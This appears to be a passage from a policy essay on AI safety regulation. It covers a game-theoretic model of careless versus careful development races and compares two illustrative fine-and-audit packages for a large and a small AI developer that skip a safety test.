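- When *p* is between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), here 33% to 78%, both would be better off careful, but carelessness pays each of them more and spreads.
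- When *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), careful development spreads without help.

Only the middle region needs a regulator. But if an authority easily and effectively punishes all careless work, it also stops risk-taking in the low-risk region, where risk-taking is beneficial in the model. An authority could avoid this if it knew *p* and *s*, but nobody knows them early in a technology's life.

Han and colleagues let the developers make an agreement instead. If both sign, both must be careful, and either the other signatory or an outside institution punishes a signatory that cheats by slowing it down. A developer that refuses to sign can take risks freely, but it gains no lead, because developers willing to sign drop their own precautions when they race against it. In simulations, the agreements preserved risk-taking in the low-risk region, reduced carelessness in the middle one, and left the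 high-risk region as safe as before. The reduction in carelessness was especially clear where punishment also set the punisher back heavily. Where punishment was inefficient, some developers signed and cheated, much as Tarn Labs did.

The result supports punishing companies that break their safety promises, as SB 53 does, but it is a poor argument for letting them choose whether to make any, because the model assumes that a disaster harms only the careless developer. Suppose the race above takes a careful developer 100 stages, so the prize is $10 billion. With a 20% chance of disaster, two careless developers together gain about $1.3 billion more than two careful ones over the 67 stages the careless pair needs to finish. If the disaster would also cost other people more than about $6.7 billion, society is worse off when both developers are careless. The region in which the model implies over-regulation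 may therefore be very small for frontier AI. The model also assumes two equal developers, a short race and an institution that always catches cheats.

### Two packages applied to two companies

Suppose one developer has $30 billion in revenue. Another has $50 million in revenue, but has trained a model above California's compute threshold and spends $400 million of its investors' money on research each year. Under the earlier assumptions about lost sales, skipping a four-week test for a danger to third parties would gain the large company about $115 million and the small one about $192,000.

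Package A resembles current American law. The fine is $1 million and applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Companies describe their tests in their own words. Outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering the large company's lapse and a 5% chance of discovering the small one's.

Package B covers both companies. The maximum fine is 3% of revenue or research spending, whichever is higher, which comes to $900 million for the large company and $12 million for the small one. Both companies fill in a standard test record, and all their staff can safely report to officials. Only the large company undergoes an audit. The chance of discovery is 90% for the large company and 50% for the small one.

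In both packages, half of the discovered violations that carry a fine result in the maximum fine. There is only a 10% chance that customers object, because the danger is to strangers. If they do object, the large company loses 1% of a year's revenue and the small one loses 25%.

| Amounts in thousands of dollars | $30 billion company | $50 million company |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from skipping the test | 115,000 | 192 |
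| A: expected fine | 100 | 0 |
| A: expected reputational loss | 6,000 | 63 |
| B: expected fine | 405,000 | 3,000 |
| B: expected reputational loss | 27,000 | 625 |

Under package A, neither fines nor reputational pressure is enough to deter either company, though reputation is the larger of the two for both. Under package B, the fine is enough to deter both, but reputation is enough only for the small company, which depends on a few customers and now has to show them its test record. Fines below the maximum would also work, since an average of about $256 million would deter the large company, and about $770,000 would deter the small one if reputation played no part.

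The small company's gain from skipping the test is the invented figure that matters most. A start-up may care less about four weeks of sales than about showing investors a new model before its money runs out. If the delay carried a 5% chance of losing a $500 million investment, skipping the test would be worth $25 million, while the fine and reputational loss would total less than $4 million. A rule against releasing the model until an outside evaluator has seen the test results would probably influence such a company more than a larger fine.
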